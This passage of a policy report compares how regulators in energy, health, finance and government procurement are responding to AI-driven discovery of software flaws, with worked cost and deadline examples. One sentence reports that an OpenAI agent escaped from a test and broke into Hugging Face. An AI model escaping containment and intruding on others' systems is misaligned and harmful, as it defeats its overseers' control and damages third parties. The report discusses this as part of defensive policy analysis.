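A mitigation does not count as a fix. The accounting company's coverage is 20% (100 ÷ 500) in February 2027 and 24% (120 ÷ 500) in February 2028. The figures are similar, but the first release might contain dozens of exploitable flaws, while the second contains none that the company knows of. A regulator would therefore need separate figures for exploitable flaws.

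### Liability

A court can examine a maker's decision even if no regulator ever saw it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim compensation if a defective product injures them, damages their property, or destroys or corrupts their personal files, and they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product can be defective because its security is weak or because the maker didn't supply a security update that it should have.

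Sistany observes that a flaw that a company found, rated and put off fixing is unusually good evidence against it. This could discourage companies from scanning, as might a duty to report known flaws. But the directive gives less protection to a company that chose not to look. A maker can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which is hard to argue if a commercially available model would have found it for a few hundred euros.

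The directive doesn't cover most of the damage that cyberattacks cause. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital can't recover the cost of a week without computers, although a patient injured by the failure might be able to. A company that loses money because a thief got in through its accounting software has to rely on its contract, and software licences usually exclude or cap liability for such losses. Claims also come years after the maker decides to ship the software.

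The United States has no equivalent federal law for software. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for Congress to make software makers liable for insecure products and to protect those that followed good development practice, but no such law passed under that administration. Simon and colleagues relied on older rules in their June 2026 survey of companies' legal exposure. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, treats a failure to take reasonable security measures as an unfair or deceptive practice. In California, people whose unencrypted data leaks because a business lacked reasonable security can claim $100 to $750 each, so a leak affecting 100,000 Californians could cost $10 million to $75 million.

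The business that held the data pays that money, and it may not be the company that wrote the faulty software. American law therefore puts more pressure on users to install patches than on makers to supply them.

Simon and colleagues expect plaintiffs to argue that a reasonable company would have used AI to find its flaws first, which seems likely. They also say that patch cycles "measured in weeks, rather than minutes" will probably fall short of expectations. That goes too far, since even CISA allows three days for its most urgent repairs. Their briefing is also advertising for a firm that defends companies in such cases.

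### Purchasing dates for national security systems

Governments can also refuse to buy a product. The clearest example from the post-quantum transition is CNSA 2.0, a set of approved algorithms that the NSA published in 2022 for national security systems, which are mainly military and intelligence computers. The set includes the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

The NSA's 2024 guidance set three deadlines for US national security systems, each with some exceptions. New purchases must support the approved algorithms from 1 January 2027. Equipment that can't support them must be phased out by the end of 2030, and the systems must use them by the end of 2031.

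The purchasing date comes first because the later dates would be hard to meet without it. A network-equipment company that wants to sell to the Pentagon in 2027 has to add ML-KEM before it bids, so it starts work years before its customers have to use the algorithm. The Pentagon then replaces much of its old equipment through ordinary renewal. A router bought in December 2026 without the new algorithms would need replacing after four years, so it is a poor purchase even before the rule takes effect.

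Very little of this depends on trust, because a laboratory can connect the router to a test machine and check whether the two agree on a key with ML-KEM. A router that passes will normally still pass months later.

### Contracts about flaws

Directive 26-04 has agencies review their existing contracts. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, expects contracting officers to write the directive's repair deadlines into work descriptions and future contracts. Wiley also warns that other companies may mistake these deadlines for a schedule that everyone should follow.

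Sistany calls federal procurement the fastest way to influence what makers ship, because it needs no new legislation. But the contract review reaches makers only indirectly. Suppose a contractor runs a benefits website on another company's database. The new contract might require the contractor to install urgent patches within three days. The contractor can press the database company to write patches faster, but if it is a small customer among thousands, it will have little influence. To reach the database company directly, the agency needs terms in its own contract for the database.

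Those terms can't simply copy CNSA 2.0, because an agency can test whether software uses ML-KEM, but not whether it is free of flaws. A contract could instead require things the agency can test or enforce, such as a current SBOM, a date when support ends, and a fix within 30 days of a confirmed serious report, with a refund if the maker is late. It could also let the agency run its own AI scan on each release and compare the results with the maker's. This would give the agency the kind of independent record that Sistany calls for.

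The cost to the maker is different too. Adding ML-KEM is largely a one-time job, while promising to fix every serious flaw within 30 days means employing enough engineers every year to do it. Suppose a maker earns $50 million a year from federal sales, of which $10 million is profit. It would spend $5 million once to keep those sales, but if the repair team costs $12 million a year, the maker would do better to stop selling to the government. Buyers have more influence when many of them ask for the same terms. The Cyber Resilience Act helps, since from December 2027 public buyers in the EU must consider whether a maker can handle vulnerabilities effectively, although they may still buy from one that can't.

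Even with these limits, purchasing rules carry over to AI-found flaws better than migration plans with fixed dates do. A buyer can set a condition that it can check without knowing how many flaws are left. It can also change the condition at the next renewal as AI improves, which is much quicker than amending an EU law. Repair deadlines for individual flaws remain useful for machines already in service, and a buyer can impose them on a maker by contract.

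Procurement works badly when the buyer can't switch suppliers. An agency that has run its payroll on one company's software for twenty years can't credibly threaten to leave because a patch is late. It also has no leverage over volunteers who give their code away, since they have no sale to lose. But it can require the companies that sell products built on that code to send fixes back to the maintainers, as the EU will from December 2027, and to pay for some of the maintainers' time.

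## Infrastructure that cannot be patched quickly

An agency that depends on one payroll supplier can still install that supplier's patches within days. A power company may have to wait months to patch the computer that controls a turbine, and a hospital may own scanners that nobody writes patches for any more. Regulators in these sectors have long allowed for such delays. They appear not to have shortened any of their time limits in 2026, although AI has made a long wait more dangerous.

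### Why repairs take so long

A power plant makes money only while it runs. If a 500-megawatt gas plant earns $20 on each megawatt-hour it sells, stopping it for a day to install a patch costs the owner $240,000, or about $2.9 million a year if done monthly. The owner will probably save the patches for an annual maintenance stop, so each will wait six months on average. The wait may be longer at nuclear reactors, which stop to refuel only every 18 to 24 months. Some owners pay for a second controller so they can patch one at a time while the plant runs.

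Control equipment also lasts longer than office computers, 10 to 15 years compared with three to five by NIST's rule of thumb. Trains often run for 30 years or more. A supplier may stop supporting a controller, or go out of business, long before the machine it controls wears out.

Safety checks add to the delay because a bad patch can injure someone. In 2017 Abbott released a firmware update to fix flaws in its pacemakers. About 465,000 US patients had an affected device, and each had to visit a clinic to get the update. Abbott's earlier updates had completely disabled about 0.003% of devices. At that rate, updating everyone would have disabled about 14 pacemakers. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, lists this case among many others on its *Cybersecurity* page and says it knows of no injuries from attacks in any of them.

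Some devices can't be repaired with software. According to the FDA, about 1,200 infusion pumps made by Fresenius Kabi needed new hardware in 2021, and in 2019 the agency advised patients to replace certain Medtronic insulin pumps. On American freight trains, the front of the train sends brake commands by radio to a device at the rear, which has no way to verify the sender. A researcher reported the flaw in 2012, and CISA published a warning in 2025. The railways plan to fix it by replacing roughly 75,000 devices.

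### Ten weeks for the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A utility that violates them risks fines of more than $1 million a day.

NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires a utility to check for new security patches at least every 35 days and decide which ones apply to its equipment. Within 35 days of finishing that check, the utility must install each applicable patch or write a dated plan to mitigate the flaw.

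Suppose a utility finishes a check on 1 January 2027 and a patch comes out the next day. The utility can leave the patch until its next check on 5 February, and then has until 12 March, 69 days after the release, to act. Even then it may have only a plan, with a completion date it chose itself. In *Security Patch Management*, an explainer from the regional regulator in Texas, Rosemond confirms that one of the utility's senior managers can approve an extension. A federal agency, by contrast, gets three days for the worst flaws on its public servers.

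The rule covers only equipment that accepts updates and has a source of patches. A flaw therefore comes under it only when somebody releases a patch, as ReliabilityFirst, another regional regulator, points out in *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018). A columnist on the industry site Energy Central notes that a utility still running Windows XP, for which Microsoft stopped issuing regular patches in 2014, doesn't break the rule however serious XP's flaws are. The columnist wants utilities to track and deal with dangerous flaws whether or not a patch exists. That would suit AI-found flaws much better, since finders will increasingly publish them before a fix is ready.

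The rule also applies only to systems that NERC classes as high or medium impact, and NERC (2026) acknowledged in a January roadmap that most of the operational technology that runs the grid is now outside those two classes. A generating plant is usually classed below medium impact unless it can supply at least 1,500 megawatts. Forty 50-megawatt wind farms may each be too small for the patching rule, but together they supply 2,000 megawatts, and an attacker who reached all of them through a shared supplier could do as much damage as one who shut down a very large plant. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that FERC's auditors found affiliates and vendors with this kind of shared control.

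The new standards FERC approved in 2026 were not a response to AI. NERC had asked in 2024 for changes that would let utilities run several virtual computers on one machine, and FERC (2026) approved them in March. The revised patching rule, NERC's *CIP-007-7*, keeps both 35-day limits. It takes effect at the start of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after 26 May 2026, which is 1 July 2028. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives that date, but Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028, which is too early. In August FERC also approved wider monitoring inside utilities' networks, which it had largely ordered before Mythos Preview existed.

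Utilities did get offers of help after April. According to S&P Global (2026), the June order that led to Gold Eagle also directed agencies to give local utilities and rural hospitals easier access to AI security tools. *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, goes further, citing Mythos Preview as a reason for FERC to act on the security of the grid and the data centres that connect to it.

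A three-day limit for every machine would be a mistake, because the gas plant would have to stop too often. But NERC's rule allows the same 35 days for the firewalls and login servers around a control system as for the controllers inside it. These outer machines run fairly ordinary software that a utility can usually patch without stopping a turbine, and attackers tend to start with them. *Electric Year in Review* (2026), by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a group that exploited flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products within 48 hours of disclosure and then passed its access to other attackers. NERC could shorten the limit for the outer machines and keep 35 days for the controllers.

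### Medical devices, water and rail

Since March 2023, US law has required makers of new connected medical devices to supply patches. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) explains that they must do so on a regular schedule or, for the most serious flaws, as soon as possible. The law gives no number of days, but under FDA guidance from 2016, a maker that learns of a dangerous flaw should warn customers within 30 days and supply a fix within 60. If it meets both limits and some other conditions, it doesn't have to file a formal report about the repair.

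These limits apply to the maker and don't set a deadline for hospitals to install the fix. Morgan Lewis adds that some software changes need a new submission to the FDA, and that the agency's 2025 guidance doesn't address older devices that can't be patched.

The FDA issued its latest guidance on 3 February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. Blue Goat Cyber, a consultancy, notes that the guidance's recommendations are not binding. By September the only additions to the agency's cybersecurity page were papers by outside bodies, such as *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026), which covers judging the risks of devices that use new technologies. The FDA still acts on individual flaws. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports a recall of medical imaging software in November.

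American water systems have even fewer obligations. A 2018 law requires those that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, every five years. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections, but withdrew the plan after several states and water associations challenged it in court. Railways have had stricter rules since 2022, when the Transportation Security Administration ordered the larger ones to separate their control networks from their office networks and patch critical systems in a "timely" way.

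| Sector (US) | Time limit | New patch limit after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, larger systems | Check for patches every 35 days, then install or plan within 35 days | None |
| Medical devices | Warn customers within 30 days and supply a fix within 60 (guidance for makers) | None found |
| Water | Risk assessment every five years, no patch limit | None found |
| Rail | "Timely" patching according to risk | None found |

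### Keeping attackers away from the flaw

Operators who can't fix a flaw can make it harder to reach, most simply by taking the machine off the internet. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a small water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Such controllers were open to the internet, and many still had their default passwords. Staff switched to manual control, and customers kept their water. Disconnecting the controller beforehand would have stopped the attack without a patch.

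Operators can rarely disconnect control systems completely, because engineers need to work remotely and managers need production figures. They therefore divide the network into zones and let traffic cross only at a few points. An attacker then has to get through the office network and one of those points before reaching a controller.

This defence often fails at the crossing points. In 73% of Dragos's incident-response cases, attackers exploited or reused passwords for remote-access gateways or jump hosts, the computers through which engineers enter the inner network. The figure covers only companies that needed help, so it leaves out attacks that a divided network stopped, but it does suggest which machines an operator should patch first. AISI's simulated power plant suggests something similar, since Mythos Preview first got stuck in its office section.

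An attack that reaches only office computers can still stop operations if the operator isn't sure where the attackers are. In May 2021 criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline for about five days to keep the attack from spreading to the pipeline's control systems.

Manual operation limits the damage when other defences fail. In December 2015 attackers used stolen passwords to enter the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. But the attackers had also destroyed the software in some equipment, and the companies were still working with reduced control systems months later. *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article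 in POWER Magazine from the equipment maker Siemens Energy, also warns that recovery takes much longer than the attack, and puts the time AI needs to exploit a flaw at 15 minutes.

This fallback requires crews who can run the equipment by hand, and remote solar and wind farms often have no staff on site. Manual operation may still become more important, because US policy has been moving from preventing attacks towards recovering from them. In June, CISA's acting chief called major disruptions to infrastructure inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*).

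### A removal date for unsupported devices

Dividing a network works only if the devices at its boundary are secure, and every maker eventually stops patching old models. On 5 February 2026, in Binding Operational Directive 26-02, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported "edge devices" such as firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways. In a joint fact sheet, the FBI, CISA and Britain's NCSC warn that state-backed hackers use these devices to get into networks and stay there.

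The timetable in Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* gives these dates, counting from 5 February:

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update devices to a supported version if one exists, unless this would disrupt critical work |
| 5 May 2026 | List the devices they own that are on CISA's list of unsupported models |
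| 5 February 2027 | Remove devices whose support had already ended |
| 5 August 2027 | Remove the other unsupported edge devices they have identified |

The directive's last deadline, at 24 months, is for agencies to have a permanent process for tracking these devices, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* adds that the order also covers network equipment and hosted services that contractors run for agencies. There appears to be no public count of the devices agencies have found or removed so far.

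CISA acted two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, in response to attacks on Cisco firewalls in 2025. The attackers exploited two flaws, and CISA's *ED 25-03* told agencies to upgrade the models they were keeping and disconnect the unsupported ones. An agency that has already replaced its old firewalls doesn't have to disconnect one during an attack.

The directive also shows why deadlines matter. A 2016 White House budget-office policy, which SANS links to the directive, called for agencies to phase out unsupported systems but set no common deadline. Ten years later, agencies still had enough unsupported systems for CISA to issue an order.

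A dated plan works here, as it would for PHP 8.1, because the agency can look up when support for a router ends, count its routers and order new ones, much as it can count systems that use RSA. The main difference is that the new routers will lose support too. An agency with 1,000 edge devices, each with ten years of support, has to replace about 100 a year indefinitely.

Replacing old devices makes repair possible, but new devices also have undiscovered flaws and will need it too. The Ivanti attacks show how little time there may be to repair a supported product.

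Utilities could follow a similar timetable for the firewalls and gateways around their plants. Controllers are harder to replace, because doing so can mean testing and recertifying the turbine or pump they run. A regulator could require operators to replace them at the next major overhaul and isolate them until then. Like the "next major upgrade" in CISA's repair deadlines, the overhaul would need a date.

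### Memory-safe code

Rust, a memory-safe language, would normally have added the length check that the video library's programmer forgot. With that check, the program would stop when a field was too long, so an attacker could crash the library but not use this mistake to take over the machine.

A crash can still be serious if the program protects a power line. Programmers can also switch off some of the language's checks in marked parts of the code, and no language can detect that they forgot to require a password.

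The US government's plan for moving to memory-safe languages is much weaker than its plan for encryption. In guidance from 2024 and 2025, CISA and the FBI asked companies whose products serve critical infrastructure to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026. The roadmap should show which code the company will deal with first, such as code that faces the network or handles encryption. Products whose support ends before 2030 are exempt. The guidance is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the work.

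A deadline for rewriting all old code in safer languages would be hard to justify. Google reduced memory errors in Android mainly by using safer languages for new code and leaving most old code alone. This worked because flaws in the old code became rarer as people found and fixed them. AI now finds old flaws that people missed, so makers may have to rewrite the most exposed old parts sooner than Google did. Controllers that can't accept new software won't benefit from either approach.

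Set against the five features that the post-quantum playbook relied on, replacing edge devices fits well and rewriting code fits only in part:

| | Post-quantum migration | Unsupported edge devices | Memory-safe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness known in advance | Yes | Yes, makers announce when support ends | The type of mistake is known, but not where each one is |
| Replacement ready | Yes | Usually, as a newer model | The languages are, but someone must rewrite each program |
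| Possible to list | Yes, after a long search | Yes, by model and version | Yes, by the maker |
| Work ends | For each system, if the new algorithm holds | For each device, until its successor loses support | For each rewritten part, but only for memory errors |
| Notice | Years | 12 to 18 months for the first removals, longer for later models | A date for plans only |
| Who pays first | Owners and makers | The device's owner or contractor | The maker, or volunteers |

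### Who pays

Federal agencies buy new routers out of public budgets, and software companies can spread the cost of a rewrite over all their customers. Utilities have less freedom because they usually need a regulator's approval to recover spending through customers' bills. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026) reports that this may limit their investment in technology. OpenAI has offered power companies help through Daybreak, its $1 billion cybersecurity programme. That may help them find and patch flaws, but it is less useful when a controller needs replacing.

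Small operators face the highest cost per customer. If a town with 1,200 households has to spend $60,000 to buy and install new gateways, each household pays $50. A city with 500,000 households could spend ten times as much, and each household would pay $1.20. The town's council might reasonably decide that a new pump is more urgent, so a removal date for small water systems would need to come with grants.

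## Financial supervisors

A large bank's supervisors inspect its computers, question its directors and can restrict its business until it fixes a problem, whereas a small water company may hear little from any security regulator between risk assessments. Since May 2026, financial supervisors have been pressing banks to patch faster and prepare for break-ins. Many of them were already working together on the post-quantum transition, so the two efforts can be compared directly within finance.

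### Project Leap and the G7 roadmap

Project Leap, the trial of quantum-resistant payment messages that Askarov presents as a model, is a series of experiments by European central banks and the Bank for International Settlements. In 2023 the French and German central banks set up an encrypted link between Paris and Frankfurt that combined old and post-quantum algorithms, and sent payment messages over it. The Bank of Italy and the payment network Swift then joined a second round, in which the team put post-quantum signatures on transfers in a test version of the euro area's main payment system. The transfers went through, but the system took longer to check the new signatures. Even a fraction of a second per payment could matter for a system that handles hundreds of thousands a day.

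The central banks could run these tests because the new algorithms already existed, but they can't test a patch for a flaw that nobody has found.

In January 2026 the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which brings together security officials from finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, published a roadmap for the whole financial sector's move to post-quantum cryptography. Its six phases are raising awareness, taking an inventory, assessing risk, migrating, testing and monitoring. The group suggests moving the most critical systems by about 2030 to 2032 and the rest by 2035, close to the national dates. The roadmap is not binding, and the group said it was not setting regulatory expectations.

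A voluntary timetable is still useful here, because banks can't change their cryptography on their own. If one bank starts signing payments with ML-DSA before the receiving bank can check those signatures, the payments fail. The two banks have to agree on a date or support both algorithms for a while. A shared timetable is less necessary for security patches, which a bank can usually install without coordinating with other banks.

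### The European Central Bank's letter

On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to the chief executives of all the banks that the ECB supervises directly. There are 110 of these banks, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). They include the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, *ECB tells banks*, 2026).

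Buch's (2026) letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, gave each bank until 31 October to send its supervisors an action plan setting out concrete measures, the staff and money for them, the people responsible and a timetable. She called the change in the threat "long-term", so the ECB expects more than a temporary wave of patches.

Most urgently, she asked banks to patch faster and on a large scale. Banks should list their software, including open-source components and suppliers' products, and reduce what outsiders can reach from the internet. They should patch systems at the edge of their networks first, then cloud services and internal systems, starting with the critical ones. They need enough staff to handle larger and more frequent batches of patches, and a procedure for making emergency fixes quickly without destabilising the bank. Where a supplier runs the system, the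 contract should require the same speed.

She also asked for closer monitoring of logs and network traffic, and for checks on whether suppliers are ready to patch faster. Over the longer term, banks should replace unsupported technology or shield it, divide their networks, and rehearse for attacks that exploit zero-days or disable a cloud provider. Directors have to decide whether the budget is large enough for all this.

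The order of work resembles CISA's, with exposed machines first. But CISA gives US agencies a set number of days to fix each flaw, while Buch set a deadline only for the plan. If one bank promises to patch its public servers within three days and another within 20, neither breaks a published limit. A supervisor who has read both plans can ask the second bank why it needs so long, and may accept the answer if that bank runs a payments mainframe that can't restart during the week. This is a reasonable way to supervise 110 very different banks, but outsiders will find the result hard to judge because they see neither the plans nor the answers.

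A bank would be unwise to treat the letter as advice, though Pape goes a little too far in describing it as an order. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) explains that the letter rests on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has bound banks since January 2025. If an inspection finds that a bank is breaking DORA, the ECB can order changes. Buch also told banks to deal without delay with security weaknesses found in earlier inspections.

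She offered them some relief in return. The ECB moved its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and said it might postpone some inspections and less relevant repairs. The engineers who install patches often have to help with such paperwork. But the ECB will now wait five more months for data that could have shown how well banks were doing before they started on their plans.

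The ECB had received the plans by early December and was reviewing them, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. Buch said on 7 December that the ECB would share its findings and good practices with the industry. There appears to be no public count of how many banks sent a plan on time or how many plans the ECB found inadequate.

The letter also promised a separate one about quantum computers. In December, Καρδαμπίκης (2026) relayed in *ΕΚΤ* a Financial Times report that the ECB was preparing to ask the largest banks how far they had got with new encryption and to press them to speed up. Boston Consulting Group estimates that a compressed migration could cost banks worldwide $25 billion. The ECB first asked for plans to defend against AI, although experts had known about the quantum problem for three decades.

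| | G7 post-quantum roadmap | ECB letter on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Addressed to | The financial sector in the G7 countries | 110 banks |
| Force | Voluntary | Supervisory demand, backed by DORA |
| Dates | 2030–2032 for critical systems, 2035 for the rest | 31 October 2026 for a plan; each bank proposes the other dates |
| Main need for cooperation | Both ends of a connection must support the new algorithm | Suppliers must deliver patches, and banks should share warnings |
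| End of the work | When systems have migrated, if the algorithms hold | None |

### Britain's statement and its successors

Two months earlier, on 15 May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the UK Treasury had issued a joint statement on AI and cyber resilience. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the three called on firms to act on governance, vulnerability handling, suppliers, network and data protection, and recovery. Buch's letter covers much the same subjects, but the joint statement appears to set no date by which every firm must submit a plan.

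The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which British banks and insurers work with the authorities, issued more specific advice in June. It expects the time available for repairs to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours. The guidance is voluntary, but if a bank ignores it, its supervisor may well ask what the bank is doing instead.

The FCA also reviewed how several firms were coping. It found that the discovery of vulnerabilities was accelerating faster than firms' ability to respond.

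Anthropic's lattice results then connected the two problems. On 1 December Katharine Braddick, head of the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, told a parliamentary committee that she was concerned about the new cryptographic research. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reports that British banks and insurers now face calls to make contingency plans in case an algorithm proves weak. A day later the Bank told lenders to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026).

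The two messages are compatible. A bank should move to ML-KEM quickly and also know what it would do if ML-KEM failed. The plan for such a failure is much like the plan for a zero-day: find every system that uses the algorithm, disconnect or shield the most exposed ones, and install a replacement when one is available. The post-quantum programme began as a scheduled replacement, and British supervisors are now adding an emergency procedure to it.

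### Five other jurisdictions

Elsewhere, authorities have mostly used letters, bulletins and joint working groups. The entries below come from the survey by Crisanto and colleagues.

| | Form of the request | What firms should do | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Open letters from two regulators | Patch faster, expose fewer systems, test controls | Industry roundtables and a checklist for directors |
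| Canada | Two bulletins on technology risk | Consider ways to strengthen resilience; keep directors informed | Talks with industry on responsible use of AI |
| Hong Kong | Supervisory circular | Review defences on the assumption that attacks come at machine speed | Task force, and a new recovery test in development |
| Japan | Formal request from the regulator and central bank | Take short-term measures against the new threat | Working group of authorities, banks and technology firms |
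| Singapore | Task force with the banks' association | Use guidance that the task force will develop | Sharing of ways to use AI for defence |

Hong Kong's circular and Japan's formal request put more pressure on a bank than Canada's bulletins, which offer points to consider. But the supervisor's next visit may matter more than the form of the document. Australia's regulators can follow a letter by enforcing their existing binding security standards. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has gone further by creating a division for "IT spotlight" inspections. These take far less time than a full review, so inspectors can visit soon after an incident or a change in the threat.

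None of these entries includes a maximum number of days for installing a patch.

### The same rules, carried out faster

Crisanto and colleagues, whose views are their own and not those of the Bank for International Settlements, conclude that the authorities are converging. Almost none wants separate cyber rules for AI. Under international standards, banks are already expected to identify their critical operations, map what those operations depend on, patch their systems and test their recovery. Insurers and payment systems have similar standards. AI shortens the time available for each task but leaves the list of tasks mostly unchanged.

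A practical advantage of this position is that supervisors can change what they expect of banks without waiting for a legislature. If a rule says that a bank must patch "promptly", a supervisor could accept 30 days in 2020 and require three days in 2026. A law that set the limit at 30 days would have become too lenient, and one that set it at three hours might force a bank to install patches it had not tested.

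The same flexibility lets a slow bank stay slow if nobody presses it. The survey shows that supervisors agree with each other, but it covers only what authorities wrote and does not measure whether banks followed the advice or how quickly they responded. The approach depends on supervisors who have enough experts, review patching often and can demand changes before an attack.

Crisanto and colleagues do see a need for additional controls where banks run their own AI agents. A bank should list those agents, log what they do, limit the tools and data they can reach, require a person to approve high-impact actions, and have a reliable way to stop the agents. Crisanto and colleagues also warn banks not to expect AI defences to make up for neglected basic security.

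### The United States

American supervisors are the main test of whether existing rules are enough, because they had done the least to tighten them. At the end of May they had set no formal expectations about AI and cyber risk, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). That spring, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, noted that a sound understanding of new AI security tools "can be important for cyber risk management" (quoted in *Regulatory Dispatch*, 2026). That statement does not require banks to change anything.

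Little had changed by September. For the United States, Crisanto and colleagues list a speech and congressional testimony by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. She told Congress that AI had dramatically sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, including banks. She also wants banks to remain free to adopt AI in ways that suit them. New York's state regulator has issued fuller guidance on how firms should respond when the cyber threat rises.

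The federal position began to change in December, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, asked for comments on overhauling its IT examinations to deal with AI agents, quantum computers and outside suppliers. Because the FDIC is only consulting, new examinations are probably months away.

The FDIC has been narrowing what its examiners look at. In a December 2025 memo, it told them to concentrate on "material financial risks", as Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule* (2026) reported. The FDIC describes this as a move away from "risk management process". In testimony to Congress in June, Hill (2026) said the FDIC and the OCC expected to finish a joint rule within weeks. The rule would reserve formal criticism for the issues that matter most to a bank's safety and for certain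 violations of law.

Both agencies proposed that rule in October 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. Supporters of the change can point to Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 after losses on bonds and a run on its deposits. An examiner who spends a week checking meeting minutes has less time to look for such risks.

Patching, however, is largely a matter of process. If a bank needs 60 days to patch its public servers and has never had a break-in, an ECB supervisor can tell it to speed up. An FDIC examiner who has to concentrate on material financial risks must first argue that slow patching threatens the bank's finances. The argument is good, because an attack that stopped payments for a week could start a run on deposits, but the examiner would have no loss to cite.

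A senior senator has asked the agencies to drop the limits on examiners, and state attorneys general want Congress to pass a law. The case for dropping the limits is stronger, because examiners could ask about patching at their next visit, whereas a law would take much longer and might set a deadline for patching that AI soon made obsolete.

American banks must notify their federal regulator of a serious incident within 36 hours, and the government offers them help with finding and fixing flaws through Gold Eagle. The ECB's letter also affects some of them, because a bank that runs the same software in Frankfurt and New York will usually patch it in both places.

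### Assuming that the attacker gets in

Supervisors increasingly ask what happens after a break-in. Buch told banks to assume that attackers will breach their outer defences, perhaps with a zero-day. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, warned in June that response times had shrunk from days to minutes, according to Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences*.

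Public data show that the time from patch to attack is days, so the figure of minutes is easier to defend as a measure of how fast attackers move once inside. The security firm CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another. At that speed, if a bank's night shift takes an hour to look at an alarm, the attacker will already have reached a second machine.

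AI can help with that stage too. In July an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the company used AI tools to spot the break-in and work through over 17,000 recorded events within hours instead of days.

European supervisors were testing recovery before these models existed. The Next Web (2026) reports that ECB president Christine Lagarde said in June that 109 banks had gone through a stress test for AI-powered attacks. The ECB's 2024 test also covered 109 banks, so she was probably referring to that one. The 2024 scenario assumed that every preventive measure had failed and that an attack had damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The scenario is still useful, but the test did not assess how banks would cope with many such attacks in quick succession.

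Recovery targets give supervisors something definite to check. Under international guidance from 2016, payment systems and clearing houses should be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption. British banks must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, such as card payments. This is the longest an interruption can last before it causes intolerable harm to customers or markets. Since March 2025, banks have had to show that they can stay within these limits.

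Meeting such a target is harder after an attack than after a power cut. Suppose attackers use a zero-day in a remote-access gateway to enter a payment system and scramble its database at 9 a.m. The operator has a copy from midnight and could restore it by 10.30, half an hour inside the two-hour target. But the gateway still has the flaw, so the attackers could return by 10.45. Staff have to disconnect the gateway before restoring the database, which locks out engineers who work from home. If the attackers entered three weeks earlier, the midnight copy may contain their tools. The operator also has to reconstruct nine hours of payments from banks' records.

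A quick restart can therefore make things worse, and a supervisor who insists on a restart within two hours in every case may push an operator into reconnecting an infected system. Tests should measure how long both a restart and a clean recovery take.

### Allowing planned downtime

The Institute of International Finance, an association of large financial firms, argues that faster patching will require banks to update their systems outside the usual maintenance hours. It wants supervisors to treat this planned downtime as responsible practice, not as a failure. Banks would benefit from this leniency, but the argument is sound.

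A bank that promises to keep its payment app running 99.9% of the time can be offline for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If each round of patches takes the app down for 30 minutes, a bank that patches once a month meets this target. One that patches every week is offline for about two hours and misses it, with availability of 99.7%. A supervisor who looks only at availability would criticise the bank that patches weekly, even though it is safer.

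Supervisors could count planned and unplanned interruptions separately, and set a limit for each. Planned interruptions still need a limit because they, too, can leave customers unable to pay for essentials such as petrol. That limit would also give banks a reason to buy a second system that can take over while they patch the first, as some power plants do with their controllers.

### Suppliers that many banks share

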